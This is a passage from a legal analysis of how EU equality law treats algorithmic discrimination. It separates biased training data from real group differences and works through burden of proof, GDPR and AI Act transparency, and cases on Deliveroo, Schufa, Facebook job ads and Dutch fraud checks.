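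The requirement of a genuine need stopped the lender from simply naming a more convenient aim, but it is less helpful here because many companies need future managers. Still, the employer wants people who could manage well, and its promotion records are an inaccurate guide to who they are. The aim must also be unrelated to sex, which is hard to argue if the prediction is right only because managers prefer men. A court should therefore not treat a difference as ground truth in the organisation's favour if the organisation's own discrimination sustains it.

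### Kokott's argument about existing inequality

In *YS v NK* (2020), Kokott, who had advised the Court in *Test-Achats*, suggested another way to distinguish between disparities. An Austrian man argued, among other things, that an austerity measure discriminated indirectly against men by cutting a type of large pension used in the 1990s. As Weerts and colleagues report, Kokott thought that any greater effect on men would arise because men still earned more on average and held more management posts. Since the measure did not worsen economic inequality between the sexes, she considered the requirements for justifying it "correspondingly lower".

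Weerts and colleagues draw from her opinion the general principle that an organisation can justify a disparity more easily if the practice does not create or reinforce structural inequality, meaning a lasting disadvantage built into how society works. They warn that the Court does not apply such ideas consistently, and an Advocate General's opinion does not bind it.

Kokott's reasoning implies that the lender in case 2 should face a stricter test if B is poorer than A. The lender's model responds to an existing difference in repayment, but refusing more loans in B is likely to widen the gap between A and B, because people who cannot borrow find it harder to start a business or buy a home. In *YS v NK*, by contrast, the people who lost money belonged to the better-off group, so the cuts, if anything, brought men and women closer together. The reasoning would be more useful to the car insurer,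 whose use of engine size mostly costs men money.

### Feedback from repeated decisions

A single round of decisions may not show whether a model makes inequality worse. In *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination*, Xenidis (2021) warns that algorithms trained on unequal data can create feedback loops that reinforce disadvantage. Gerards and Xenidis add that algorithms can spread discrimination faster and more widely than people can.

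Some feedback loops distort the records. Suppose 5% of benefit claimants in each of two districts commit fraud. A welfare office checks 100 claimants in district A and 200 in district B, and finds 5 frauds in A and 10 in B. If it divides next year's checks in proportion to the frauds it found, it will again check twice as many people in B and again find twice as many frauds there. The office could repeat this for decades without learning that the fraud rates are equal. This is biased training, and the office could discover it by dividing the number of frauds found in each district by the number of checks made there.

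Other loops change people's lives, and then even perfect records will not reveal the problem. In the example based on Chouldechova's equation, 200 people in A and 300 in B would default, and the lender wrongly refuses 80 sound borrowers in A and 120 in B. In each group the number of wrong refusals is 0.4 times the number of would-be defaulters. Some of the wrongly refused people may get into difficulty as a result, perhaps because they could not repair the van they need for work. Let h be the share of them who can no longer repay by the next year, and r the share of would-be defaulters whose finances recover. If the model's positive predictive value and false-negative rate stay the same, the number of would-be defaulters D changes each year as follows:

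Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ × (1 + 0.4h − r)

The rates h and r below are invented, and the table shows the gap between B and A in the number of would-be defaulters:

| | Gap at the start | Gap after five years |
|---|---|---|
| h = 25%, r = 0 | 100 | 161 |
| h = 25%, r = 15% | 100 | 77 |
| h = 0, r = 15% | 100 | 44 |

In the top row, the model steadily widens the gap, although the labels are always correct. A lender that retrains its model annually will keep finding unequal ground truth, and its own refusals will cause a growing share of that inequality.

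In the middle row, the gap shrinks, but by much less than in the bottom row, where the wrong refusals do no damage. Whether the model satisfies Kokott's condition therefore depends on what the outcome is compared with. Inequality has not become worse compared with the starting point, but that comparison credits the lender with recoveries that had nothing to do with it. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the harm is fairer because it isolates the effect of the lender's decisions, although what would have happened is much harder to prove.

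Feedback is not inevitable. If refused applicants can borrow elsewhere on similar terms, h will be close to zero. One small lender can also hardly change the finances of a whole group, and refusing people who would default may protect some of them from worse debt. Feedback is more plausible when all lenders rely on the same credit score, as in the earlier example of twenty lenders. A lender in that position should not assume that its model leaves existing inequality unchanged.

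### Strong evidence, but not a rule

A rule based on the source of the disparity would have to make biased training unlawful and unequal ground truth lawful, but both have exceptions. Suppose that only two of the 300 recorded defaults in B are false. At the earlier figures, checking all 300 would cost the lender €12,000 and bring it two more sound loans worth €500 each. If a small random check had found no false defaults, a court could reasonably accept the model even though a tiny part of the disparity comes from biased training. Conversely, a landlord whose model correctly predicts rent arrears may still be unable to justify using its scores to end tenancies.

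Hacker's thesis is stronger on biased training than on real differences between groups, because it has fewer exceptions there. Proof of biased training nearly settles a case if the fault is substantial and the organisation could have repaired it cheaply, because the model then fails the necessity test. Proof of unequal ground truth is less decisive. It explains why an accurate model would treat the groups differently, but the lender must still show that the model's features predict repayment within each group and that no equally good model with a smaller gap was available. A court may then also weigh the harm.

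When a disparity has both sources, the lender should have to justify each part separately. In the earlier mixed case, the real difference in repayment may justify approving 50 fewer people in B than in A, but not refusing the 50 sound borrowers whom the lender wrongly recorded as defaulters.

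## Proving where a disparity comes from

The examples so far have stated how many people in each group would actually repay, but a court does not start with that information. It has an applicant with a refusal letter and a lender whose records fit both explanations, so the outcome can depend on who has to prove what.

### The order of proof

All four directives divide the burden of proof. The claimant must first establish facts from which the court may presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that it did not discriminate, which in indirect discrimination cases usually means justifying its practice. Member states need not apply this rule in criminal cases, or where the court itself investigates the facts, as administrative courts in some countries do. Someone who challenges a welfare office's model in such a court may therefore depend on how thoroughly the judges investigate it.

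The claimant does not have to show what caused the disparity. If a lender approved 750 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 women, those figures should be enough to require the lender to justify its model. But applicants rarely have such figures. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), a case about fixed-term contracts at the Medical University of Vienna, the Court held that a claimant who cannot easily get figures about the workers concerned may rely on general labour market statistics. A woman challenging a lender's model could similarly cite national figures on how long men and women stay in their jobs, but she would first have to find out that the lender rewards years in the current job.

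### Danfoss and the opaque pay system

The Danish manufacturer Danfoss added individual supplements to its employees' basic pay. According to the ICLR law report *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), only the employer knew the criteria for the supplements. Among the 157 workers for whom the union had figures, men's average pay was 6.85% higher than women's.

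In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court dealt with pay systems that totally lack transparency. If a woman shows that women earn less on average than men across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its pay practice is not discriminatory. Without this rule, workers would have no effective way to enforce equal pay.

The Court also considered how Danfoss could defend its criteria, including "mobility", which could mean two things. If it meant the quality of people's work, and women systematically scored lower, the Court said that the employer must have misapplied it, because it was inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. In effect, the Court presumed that the labels were wrong and refused to consider that the actual quality of work might differ between women and men. If mobility meant willingness to work at varying times and places, the Court accepted that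 women might really score lower because of family duties. The employer could then justify the criterion by showing that it mattered for the specific tasks.

An employer that trains a model on managers' ratings is in much the same position as Danfoss would have been if its "mobility" criterion had meant quality of work. A lender's position is closer to the one Danfoss would have been in if the criterion had meant adaptability to variable hours and places of work, because two groups could conceivably repay at different rates.

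The Court was more cautious in *Specialarbejderforbundet i Danmark v Dansk Industri* (1995), which concerned piece rates at the porcelain maker Royal Copenhagen. Under piece rates, a gap in average pay may just reflect different output, so averages alone did not oblige the employer to justify the gap. But if nobody could identify the factors behind the rates, the employer might have to prove that the gap was not due to sex.

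### Kelly, Meister and the undisclosed model

Rejected applicants usually have no union to collect figures for them. University College Dublin rejected Patrick Kelly, a teacher, for a master's course in social science, and he believed he was better qualified than some of the women it admitted. In *Kelly* (2011), the Court held that EU law gave him no specific right to see the information he wanted. But it also held that refusing to disclose it could undermine the purpose of the rules on proof, and that the national court had to guard against this.

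Galina Meister, a systems engineer born in Russia in 1961, applied twice to a German company for a job as an experienced software developer. The company rejected her both times without an interview or reasons. She sued for discrimination on grounds of sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked for the file of the person who got the job. In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had no right to the file, but that refusing all access to information could count as evidence of discrimination. The German court could also consider that the company never interviewed her, although it did not dispute her expertise.

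The same reasoning applies when a lender will not disclose its model. The refusal is one piece of evidence, and the applicant needs others. She might show that her income and payment history meet the lender's published criteria, or that the lender approved a man with similar finances. If the lender has an online calculator, she can enter the same details several times, changing only the years in her job, and see when the result changes.

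A bank should not be able to defend itself by saying that it bought its model and cannot explain it. The decision in *Danfoss* depended on whether workers could understand the pay system, and a model is equally opaque to an applicant whether the bank is unwilling or unable to explain it.

### Who loses if the source remains unknown

Suppose the claimant has proved that the lender approves 800 people in A and 700 in B, and the lender has proved that its model matches its records perfectly. But nobody can show whether the records are wrong, as in case 1, or right, as in case 2.

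Under the ordinary rule, the lender should lose, because it has to prove that its means are appropriate and necessary, and it has not shown that refusing the last 100 people in B prevents any defaults.

A defendant can respond with Hacker's 2018 argument, as reported in Kelly-Lyth's *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023), that an organisation need not explain the factors behind a model's output because the legal test is how effective the model is. If that is right, good test results would satisfy the lender's burden, and the claimant would bear the risk of hidden faults in the records. *Cadman* gives this view some support, since an employer need not justify rewarding length of service until the worker raises serious doubts.

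Kelly-Lyth replies that existing case law may allow this approach but the legislation does not require it. Courts could ask employers to explain why the features a model relies on suit the aim. She calls the alternative the "trust us" defence, a name she borrows from the American law professor Michael Selmi. Her position is preferable here because an applicant cannot raise serious doubts about records they have never seen, while the lender can open its own files.

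Demanding certainty from the lender would be unfair. If it rechecks a random 30 of the 300 recorded defaults in B and finds no mistakes, it can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 27 of the 300 are false. A court could reasonably accept that and leave the claimant to raise a specific doubt. If the lender never checked, it should bear the risk that the records are wrong.

The court can also attribute the gap to more than one source. In *Enderby* (1993), speech therapists, nearly all of them women, earned less than pharmacists, and the employer partly blamed a shortage of pharmacists. The Court held that if a national court can determine precisely how much of a pay difference market forces explain, it must accept that part as justified. By the same logic, if a lender's disparity comes partly from false records and partly from a real difference in repayment, the lender should have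 to prove how much comes from the real difference.

### Why outcomes are missing for rejected applicants

A lender may be unable to settle the question from its own files, however carefully it keeps them, because people who never got a loan have nothing to repay. Assume that all its labels are correct, and that 95% of the people it approved in each group repaid:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
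| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 800 | 700 |
| Approved and repaid | 760 | 665 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 200 | 300 |
| Sound borrowers, lowest possible number | 760 | 665 |
| Sound borrowers, highest possible number | 960 | 965 |

The lowest figure assumes that everyone the lender refused would have defaulted, and the highest assumes that they all would have repaid. B may be much worse at repaying than A, equally good, or slightly better. Ten more years of the same records would not narrow the ranges, because the lender would still not learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

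The random approvals discussed earlier would narrow the ranges. If the lender approves 50 of the refused applicants in each group, 10 might repay in A and 25 in B. Scaled up, that is 40 sound borrowers among the 200 refused in A and 150 among the 300 refused in B. The totals are then about 800 sound borrowers in A and 815 in B, so the lender has no evidence of a real difference to justify its approval gap. If only 10 of the 50 in B repay, the total for B is about 725, and a real difference explains most of the gap. With samples this small, the estimate for B could be wrong by 30 or 40 people either way.

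At the earlier figures of €500 earned per repaid loan and €2,000 lost per default, the experiment would cost the lender €112,500 if it produced the first result. The lender could spend less by making smaller test loans or using data from changes it has already made. For example, a lender that once raised its threshold from 20% to 25% can check whether applicants between those figures repaid. Credit agencies may also know whether refused applicants repaid another lender, but those who found another lender may be better risks than those who did not.

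An employer can hardly hire at random, but it can give rejected and successful applicants the same work sample and have people who do not know the applicants' names mark it.

### Which evidence separates the sources

Several kinds of evidence help to tell a fault in training from a real difference:

| Evidence | Suggests biased training | Suggests unequal ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Second check of a sample of labels | More false defaults in B than in A | Few false labels in either group |
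| Outcomes of people the model would refuse | They repay more often in B than in A | They repay about equally often |
| Default rates among people with the same score | Lower in B | About the same |
| Audit of the target | People with the same relevant quality get different labels | The labels track the relevant quality equally well in both groups |

For the second check, the lender should sample both recorded defaults and recorded non-defaults from each group. Checking only B's recorded defaults would miss any defaults the lender failed to record in A. The checkers should not know the original label, or they may repeat it. If 20 of 60 recorded defaults in B turn out to be false, but only 2 of 60 in A, the problem closely resembles case 1.

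Error rates by group are weaker evidence, because wrong labels can hide errors, and different base rates can make false-positive rates differ even if every label is correct. Comparing people with the same score is more informative. If the model predicts a 25% risk of default for 100 people in each group, and 25 people in group A default but only 12 in group B, it overstates the risk in B. A real difference between the groups' averages does not excuse this, because the score should already reflect it. Obermeyer and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their study of the health algorithm.

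An audit of the target needs data, the developer's specification and a fixed statement of the defendant's aim. If the defendant can choose its aim after seeing the results, it will choose one that its model serves well. A court should therefore make the defendant state its aim before experts report on the model.

None of this shows whether past discrimination caused a real difference in repayment. A court would need other evidence to decide that, for example about employers or schools, and the answer matters mainly for the weighing.

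### What data protection law reveals

Kelly-Lyth observes that automation can make discriminatory criteria easier to trace and results easier to count, but that organisations are rarely open about how they use it. Applicants can seek evidence under Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people obtain the personal data that an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes a solely automated decision that significantly affects them, they can also obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

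In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, relies heavily on the score when deciding about a contract. Schufa, a German credit agency, had said that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. On that view, the agency would have had no duty to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank would have had no information about it.

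*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an agency's automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

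Under the earlier lending formula, an applicant with one missed payment who has just started a job has a predicted risk of 23%, and a lender with a 20% threshold refuses her. After two years in the job, her risk would be 19.8%. If the lender tells her this, she learns that she was refused because of her short time in the job, which is what she needs to know to start a case. She still doesn't know whether the lender's records about people in new jobs are accurate.

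### The Schufa rulings of October 2026

German courts were slow to follow the new European judgments. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice had treated the score formula and its weights as trade secrets (Blasek, 2025). In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) complained in September that most civil courts were carrying on with "business as usual".

The Federal Court of Justice ruled on four Schufa cases on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. In 2023 Schufa had sent a man a table of all the scores it had passed on about him in the previous twelve months. For enquiries from the same bank, his predicted probability of meeting his obligations varied between 2.13% and 22.43%, and Schufa did not explain why. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered Schufa to disclose, among other things, the weights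 of the criteria that most strongly influenced the score. The Federal Court of Justice set this order aside, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that the Dresden court must rehear all four cases.

Schufa therefore won its appeal, but the reasoning helps applicants considerably. They have a right to an explanation only if a third party relied heavily on the score in a decision about a contract, but they do not need the bank's internal papers to prove this. They have to show that Schufa sent a company a score and that an adverse decision followed soon after. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless Schufa rebuts this. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth had already presumed this where the company paid for the agency's services, but several higher regional courts had been stricter.

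Once the right exists, Schufa must explain how it rates each type of data, how it weights the types against one another, and why obvious puzzles such as wildly different scores arise. It cannot avoid this by citing trade secrets in general terms.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes what she calls the "lightning-and-thunder rule" on proof, but objects that people are allowed to inspect the system only after it has harmed them. This restriction is less of a problem for people bringing discrimination claims, most of whom have already had a refusal, than for researchers and campaigners who want to find a disparity before anyone sues.

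As Pfitzer explains, the court also held that the GDPR gives no right to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is, and this limit causes more trouble. An applicant can learn that short time in a job lowered her score, but not whether Schufa's data support that. So she can identify a suspicious feature but still can't tell whether the disparity comes from biased training or unequal ground truth.

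Article 15 also covers only a person's own data, so applicants would have to pool their answers to find a disparity. If 30 of 40 men and 24 of 40 women got loans, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. Several hundred answers would be much better evidence, unless the volunteers were mainly people with bad experiences.

Germany has had a new rule on scoring, section 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act, since 20 November 2026. The industry association Bitkom (2026) had criticised an earlier draft for banning the use of address data without exception. Such a ban makes proof much simpler, because nobody has to establish why a neighbourhood's residents default more often if a scoring agency may not use their addresses.

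### What the AI Act adds, and when

The AI Act covers much of the evidence that the GDPR leaves out. Its high-risk category includes systems for hiring, assessing creditworthiness and deciding on public benefits. Under Article 10, developers of these systems must examine their data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must also address how they labelled the data and state what they assume the data measure. The developer of a health model that used spending to stand for illness would therefore have to state that assumption. Technical documentation must describe the training data, the design choices and what the system optimises, and developers must keep it for ten years.

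A claimant cannot request these documents herself. They are meant for supervisory authorities, although public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also request them. Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation, but only of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A national court may still be able to order the lender to produce the records, and if the lender has none, the court can draw the kind of inference that *Meister* allows from silence.

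The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the systems just mentioned and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Equality law still applies in the meantime, so a lender sued in early 2027 must justify its model and will struggle to do so if it cannot explain where its labels came from. The delay will, however, make it harder for the claimant to learn what to ask for.

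The delay will also leave gaps after it ends. If a private organisation's system is already in use when the duties begin, the Act covers it only once someone significantly changes its design. A bank that installs a credit model in 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could avoid the documentation duties for years. Article 86 is also of doubtful use before December 2027 because, although it is outside the postponed chapter, it depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system.

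### Germany's equality-law reform

National legislators could fill some of these gaps. Germany is preparing to reform its General Equal Treatment Act, which implements the EU directives in national law. In *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* (2026), Lorch and Streitbörger criticise the draft for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. They mention a delivery service that locked a Black courier out of his work account because its face recognition software did not recognise him, and they attribute such errors to unrepresentative data sets.

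The Act can already apply to a case like this, because its definitions do not depend on whether a person or a program made the decision. Kelly-Lyth takes the same view of European equality law in general and wants legislators to reinforce it rather than replace it. But the courier would have to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the company or its supplier has the figures on how often the software fails for Black and white users. Kelly-Lyth proposes mandatory algorithmic impact assessments to make such information available. A German reform could go further and give people who suspect discrimination a right to see a model's results for each group.

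It could also fix a timing problem. Under the current Act, someone who suspects discrimination generally has two months to make a claim. The GDPR gives an organisation one month to answer a request for information, and up to three if the request is complex. A rejected applicant who immediately asks how the model assessed her may therefore get an answer only after the deadline has passed.

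## How courts and equality bodies have judged algorithmic systems

European courts and equality bodies have decided only a handful of cases about algorithmic discrimination. Unions, charities and campaign groups brought most of them, rather than individual applicants. Several of the systems were much simpler than machine-learned models. But the cases still show which defences work and how much courts and equality bodies want to know about the source of a disparity.

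### Deliveroo's ranking of riders

On 31 December 2020, a labour judge signed an order of the Tribunale di Bologna (2021) concerning the food delivery company Deliveroo. Until November 2020, riders in Italy could book work sessions every Monday for the following week. The 15% of riders with the best scores could book from 11 a.m., the next 25% from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m. Each group could choose only from the sessions that earlier groups had left. One rider, who had been in all three groups, testified that he could book as many as 40 hours in the first, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third.

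The scores depended on two figures, reliability and participation. A rider's reliability fell if he booked a session and neither cancelled it nor logged in during the first 15 minutes. His participation depended on how often he made himself available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday, when demand was highest. The app checked riders' locations and let them log in only from inside the delivery area, so a rider who was on strike or ill at home lost points.

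Riders could avoid the penalty by cancelling early, but the judge pointed out that this would let Deliveroo replace striking riders and so defeat the strike. Deliveroo denied that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice affected the scores, but it had warned riders on its own website that it might, and its only witness eventually conceded the point. The company never explained exactly how it calculated the scores. The judge held this against it because Deliveroo was best placed to provide the evidence.

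Three local branches of the CGIL union confederation had brought the case under the Italian law that implements Directive 2000/78. That law protects belief, and the judge followed Italy's Supreme Court in treating trade union activity as a form of belief. The unions offered no figures comparing strikers with other riders, but the ranking's rules and the witnesses' testimony were enough to show that the ranking could put strikers at a particular disadvantage.

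Deliveroo said that it did not know, and did not want to know, why a rider missed a session. The judge found this potentially discriminatory because the ranking treated riders who stayed away for a trivial reason the same as riders who were on strike, ill, disabled or caring for a sick child. Yet Deliveroo restored riders' scores after certain accidents at work and after a failure of the platform, and only then. It could therefore have corrected scores for other good reasons, but chose not to.

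The defence failed at the first step of the justification test. Deliveroo asserted that it could legitimately track missed sessions because its riders were self-employed, but it offered no evidence of a legitimate aim or of suitable means. With better preparation, it might have shown that it needed enough riders on Saturday evenings, but it would then have had to explain why it could not excuse a rider with a doctor's note when it already made two exceptions.

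The judge awarded the unions €50,000 and ordered Deliveroo to publish the decision. The company had already abolished the ranking, so there was no ongoing practice to stop. The formal finding covers only riders who took part in strikes, although the judge applied the same reasoning to illness, disability and childcare. Hacker also lists women among the groups that suffered discrimination, but the order contains no finding about sex.

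The judge did not consider whether missed sessions predicted future attendance, which probably depends on why a rider missed them. A rider who joined a one-day strike is likely to turn up the following week as reliably as anyone else, so a low score understates their reliability, much as biased training would. A rider with a chronic illness may miss more sessions in future, in which case a lower ranking reflects a real difference. The judge had no reason to distinguish these cases because Deliveroo had not proved its aim.

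Italian scholars have concentrated on whether the discrimination was direct or indirect. *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021) examines this question and calls the order against Deliveroo probably the first European decision on algorithmic discrimination. The judge classed the discrimination as indirect, whereas Carinci, in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, classes it as direct. The judge's view fits the Court of Justice's case law better, because the ranking also penalised riders who had overslept. The classification did not change the outcome for Deliveroo, which had failed to justify even indirect discrimination.

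### Pandemic grants and maternity leave

The British government could explain exactly how it calculated its pandemic grants for self-employed people. A discrimination claim over the grants relied on Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of other Convention rights. The Article 14 test resembles the one in EU law, but judges usually give governments more freedom in economic and social policy. The case is therefore a useful comparison, but not an interpretation of the EU directives.

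The first grant covered three months:

grant = 3 × 80% × (average annual profit ÷ 12), up to £7,500

The average covered the three tax years from 2016–17 to 2018–19. Suppose a woman normally makes £30,000 a year, but took 39 weeks of maternity leave in two of those years and made no profit while she was away. Her profits would be £30,000, £7,500 and £7,500, so she would receive £3,000 instead of £6,000. Kerry Chamberlain, an energy analyst, had taken two such periods of leave, and she sued together with The Motherhood Plan, a charity better known as Pregnant Then Screwed.

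The High Court dismissed the claim in February 2021. Mrs Justice Whipple held that the disadvantage came from the women's lower past earnings, not from the scheme. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *The Motherhood Plan v Her Majesty's Treasury* (2021). The government wanted to replace the profits people would have made in 2020 without the pandemic. It estimated them from past profits, but this estimate was more likely to be wrong for recent mothers than for others. The claimants had hardly any evidence of the effect's size, but the judges thought it realistic to accept that it existed, since new mothers almost always take significant time off work.

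The judges contrasted the scheme with *Barry v Midland Bank* (1999), in which Mrs Barry had switched from full-time to part-time work two years before she lost her job. The bank based her severance pay on her final, part-time salary. The House of Lords found no discrimination, because the payment was meant to cushion the loss of her job, which was part-time by then. The recorded figures were correct in both cases, but a recent mother's average profits, unlike Mrs Barry's final salary, did not accurately measure her loss.

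The Court of Appeal nevertheless found the scheme justified. It accepted the government's aims of paying people quickly, reducing fraud and error, avoiding new anomalies and limiting costs. Officials had designed the main structure in about a week, and tax returns were the only readily available verified information about self-employed people's earnings. To make an exception for mothers, the tax authority would have needed the mothers' own accounts of how leave had affected their profits, which it could not easily check. The judges thought this would have delayed the scheme significantly. They also said courts may review indirect discrimination less strictly than direct discrimination.

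### Hacker's criticism of the grants ruling

Hacker finds the High Court's ruling "certainly not" convincing. He regards the scheme as a case of biased modelling, which he thinks organisations generally cannot justify. He compares it to sampling bias, because the data were factually correct but taken in the wrong way. He accepts that automation was suitable and necessary to make decisions quicker and cheaper, but thinks the scheme failed to strike a fair balance. He argues that automated decisions are always quicker and cheaper, so these advantages cannot be the right measure.

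The appeal judgment supports the first half of his criticism. The judges agreed that the scheme itself put mothers at a disadvantage because it relied on figures that misrepresented their usual profits. But they did not treat this fault as a reason to demand a stronger justification.

Hacker's comparison with sampling bias is slightly off. The government used a stand-in for lost profits that fitted mothers worse than other people, and it left out their maternity leave, which would have corrected for this. That is closer to a missing feature or a badly chosen target, since nobody trained a model and the problem was not too few mothers in the data. It is still a fault in how the government built the system, so the outcome counts against a strict version of Hacker's thesis.

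The government had considered an option much like the manual recalculation that Hacker proposed. On 22 April 2020, eight days before the Chancellor of the Exchequer signed the rules, officials told him that they were exploring whether affected people could use the disputes process to have the maternity period disregarded. In May they estimated that at least 65,000 self-employed mothers had had a child in the relevant years. They noted that benefit records could identify many, but not all, of these women, and advised him not to change the calculation.

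In July the government changed the eligibility rules for parents whose profits in 2018–19 were lower because of a new child. The Court of Appeal did not accept this as proof that a much broader change was practicable, let alone at the outset.

The judges' reasoning is convincing for the first weeks of the scheme, when any delay could have put people out of business, but less so as a reason never to correct the amounts. The government could have paid the automatic grant immediately and let mothers claim the difference later, using a birth certificate and older accounts as evidence, without delaying anyone's first payment. It had more time when it paid further grants from August 2020 into 2021, but the claim challenged only the rules signed in April 2020.

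A court applying the EU directives should therefore hesitate to extend this ruling to a system in ordinary use. It would also have to disregard the part of the defence that relied on saving public money, which the Court of Justice does not accept as an aim of social policy. The need to act quickly could still support a justification, but a lender or benefits office that has used the same system for three years could not plausibly claim that it had no time to deal with maternity leave.

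### Job advertisements on Facebook

Facebook's system for delivering advertisements learns from data. In 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness placed real job advertisements on Facebook to see who would receive them. The tests covered the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, according to the American broadcaster KVIA. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, across the countries tested, men saw 90.9% of the advertisements for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of those for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher.

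Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, took these results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose decisions are not legally binding. On 18 February 2025 the Institute found that Meta Ireland, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated on grounds of sex. The Institute held that the algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, according to the CNN report *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025).

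Meta's defence failed because it did not rebut the presumption of discrimination. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* that Meta had a duty to monitor how far its algorithm promoted stereotypes and to take measures to neutralise them, but had not shown that it did so. The Institute thus looked mainly at what Meta had done to find and correct the problem, rather than at why it needed the practice.

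User behaviour partly explained the disparity. The algorithm learns from what people click on, so if men click on advertisements for mechanics more often than women, it shows those advertisements to more men. The Institute treated this as a reason for Meta to monitor the algorithm, because learning from clicks can reinforce stereotypes. However, one could also describe the disparity as unequal ground truth, since the algorithm has correctly learned a real difference in clicks.

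A simple calculation supports the Institute's approach. Suppose that Facebook can show an advertisement for a mechanic to half of a group of 5,000 men and 5,000 women, and that 5% of the men and 4% of the women would click on it. An algorithm that maximises clicks using only people's sex will show the advertisement to all the men and none of the women, and get 250 clicks. Showing it to 2,500 men and 2,500 women would get 225. Because of a difference of one percentage point in behaviour, the algorithm would exclude every woman, including the 200 who would have clicked, to gain 25 clicks. Meta's algorithm uses far more information, but it too can turn a small difference in behaviour into a large one in delivery.

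The algorithm would also get no further clicks from women, so it could not detect that their interest had grown. Besides, an employer wants good applicants, and clicks are only a rough guide to who they are. As with the health algorithm that predicted costs, the disparity seems to reflect a real difference if the aim is to get clicks, but seems to result from a badly chosen target if the aim is to find suitable candidates.

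Meta says it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender, but the complaint concerns the algorithm, which chooses who sees an advertisement after the advertiser has set up the campaign. Meta also acknowledged that the algorithm could use data about gender. A tribunal might have asked whether this made the discrimination direct, which Meta would have found much harder to defend. The Institute considered only indirect discrimination, which it could establish from the effects alone.

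The French group Fondation des Femmes also complained about Facebook. RAIBL's *French watchdog challenges meta's job ad algorithm*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, ruled against Meta in 2025. The Défenseur found Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminatory because it showed some roles disproportionately to men and others to women. Both bodies dealt with the platform's part in recruitment, even though the employers had not chosen the audience.

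### Checks on students, benefit claimants and visa applicants

Dutch students could receive a larger grant if they lived away from their parents. For about a decade, the student finance agency DUO used a risk profile to decide whose address to check. Students got higher risk scores if they were younger, were in vocational education or lived close to their parents. DUO based these criteria largely on its staff's experience. Later analysis found that students with a non-European migration background were over-represented among those it checked.

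In 2024 the education minister apologised, and the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the selection had been discriminatory because DUO had no good justification for its criteria. The government set aside €61 million to compensate students. The defence therefore failed on whether the means were appropriate. Renting a room two streets from her parents does not show that a student still lives with them, even if it may look suspicious. If students from some communities prefer to stay close to their families, the distance criterion will select honest students from those communities more often than other honest students.

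In an earlier Dutch case, decided in 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind the government's SyRI system breached the right to private life. The court did not consider whether a disparity was justified. SyRI combined data from different public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud, and authorities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The state had not disclosed the risk model, so the court could not check how it worked or whether the safeguards against discrimination were sufficient.

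A court can also order the government to investigate a system before ruling on it. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights* reports that in August 2025 a Dutch court ordered a human rights impact assessment of the system the foreign ministry uses for short-stay visas. This was an interim judgment, so it did not settle whether the system discriminates. Such an order could help in cases about what causes a disparity, because it requires the organisation to produce evidence that neither the claimant nor the judge has.

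### Passenger screening in *Ligue des droits humains*

The Court of Justice has also dealt with discrimination in a case mainly about privacy. Under Directive 2016/681, airlines send booking data on passengers flying into or out of the EU to a national police unit. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) describes how the unit compares these data with police databases and with criteria meant to indicate terrorism or serious crime. The criteria may include unusual routes, travel agencies that traffickers use, or baggage that does not suit the itinerary. Officials then review every match by hand.

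The Directive already forbade criteria based on ethnic origin, religion, sex and other protected grounds. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian case, the Court upheld the Directive but interpreted it strictly, holding that even neutral criteria must not put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The criteria must also be specific and proportionate, and take account of facts that count against suspicion as well as those that support it.

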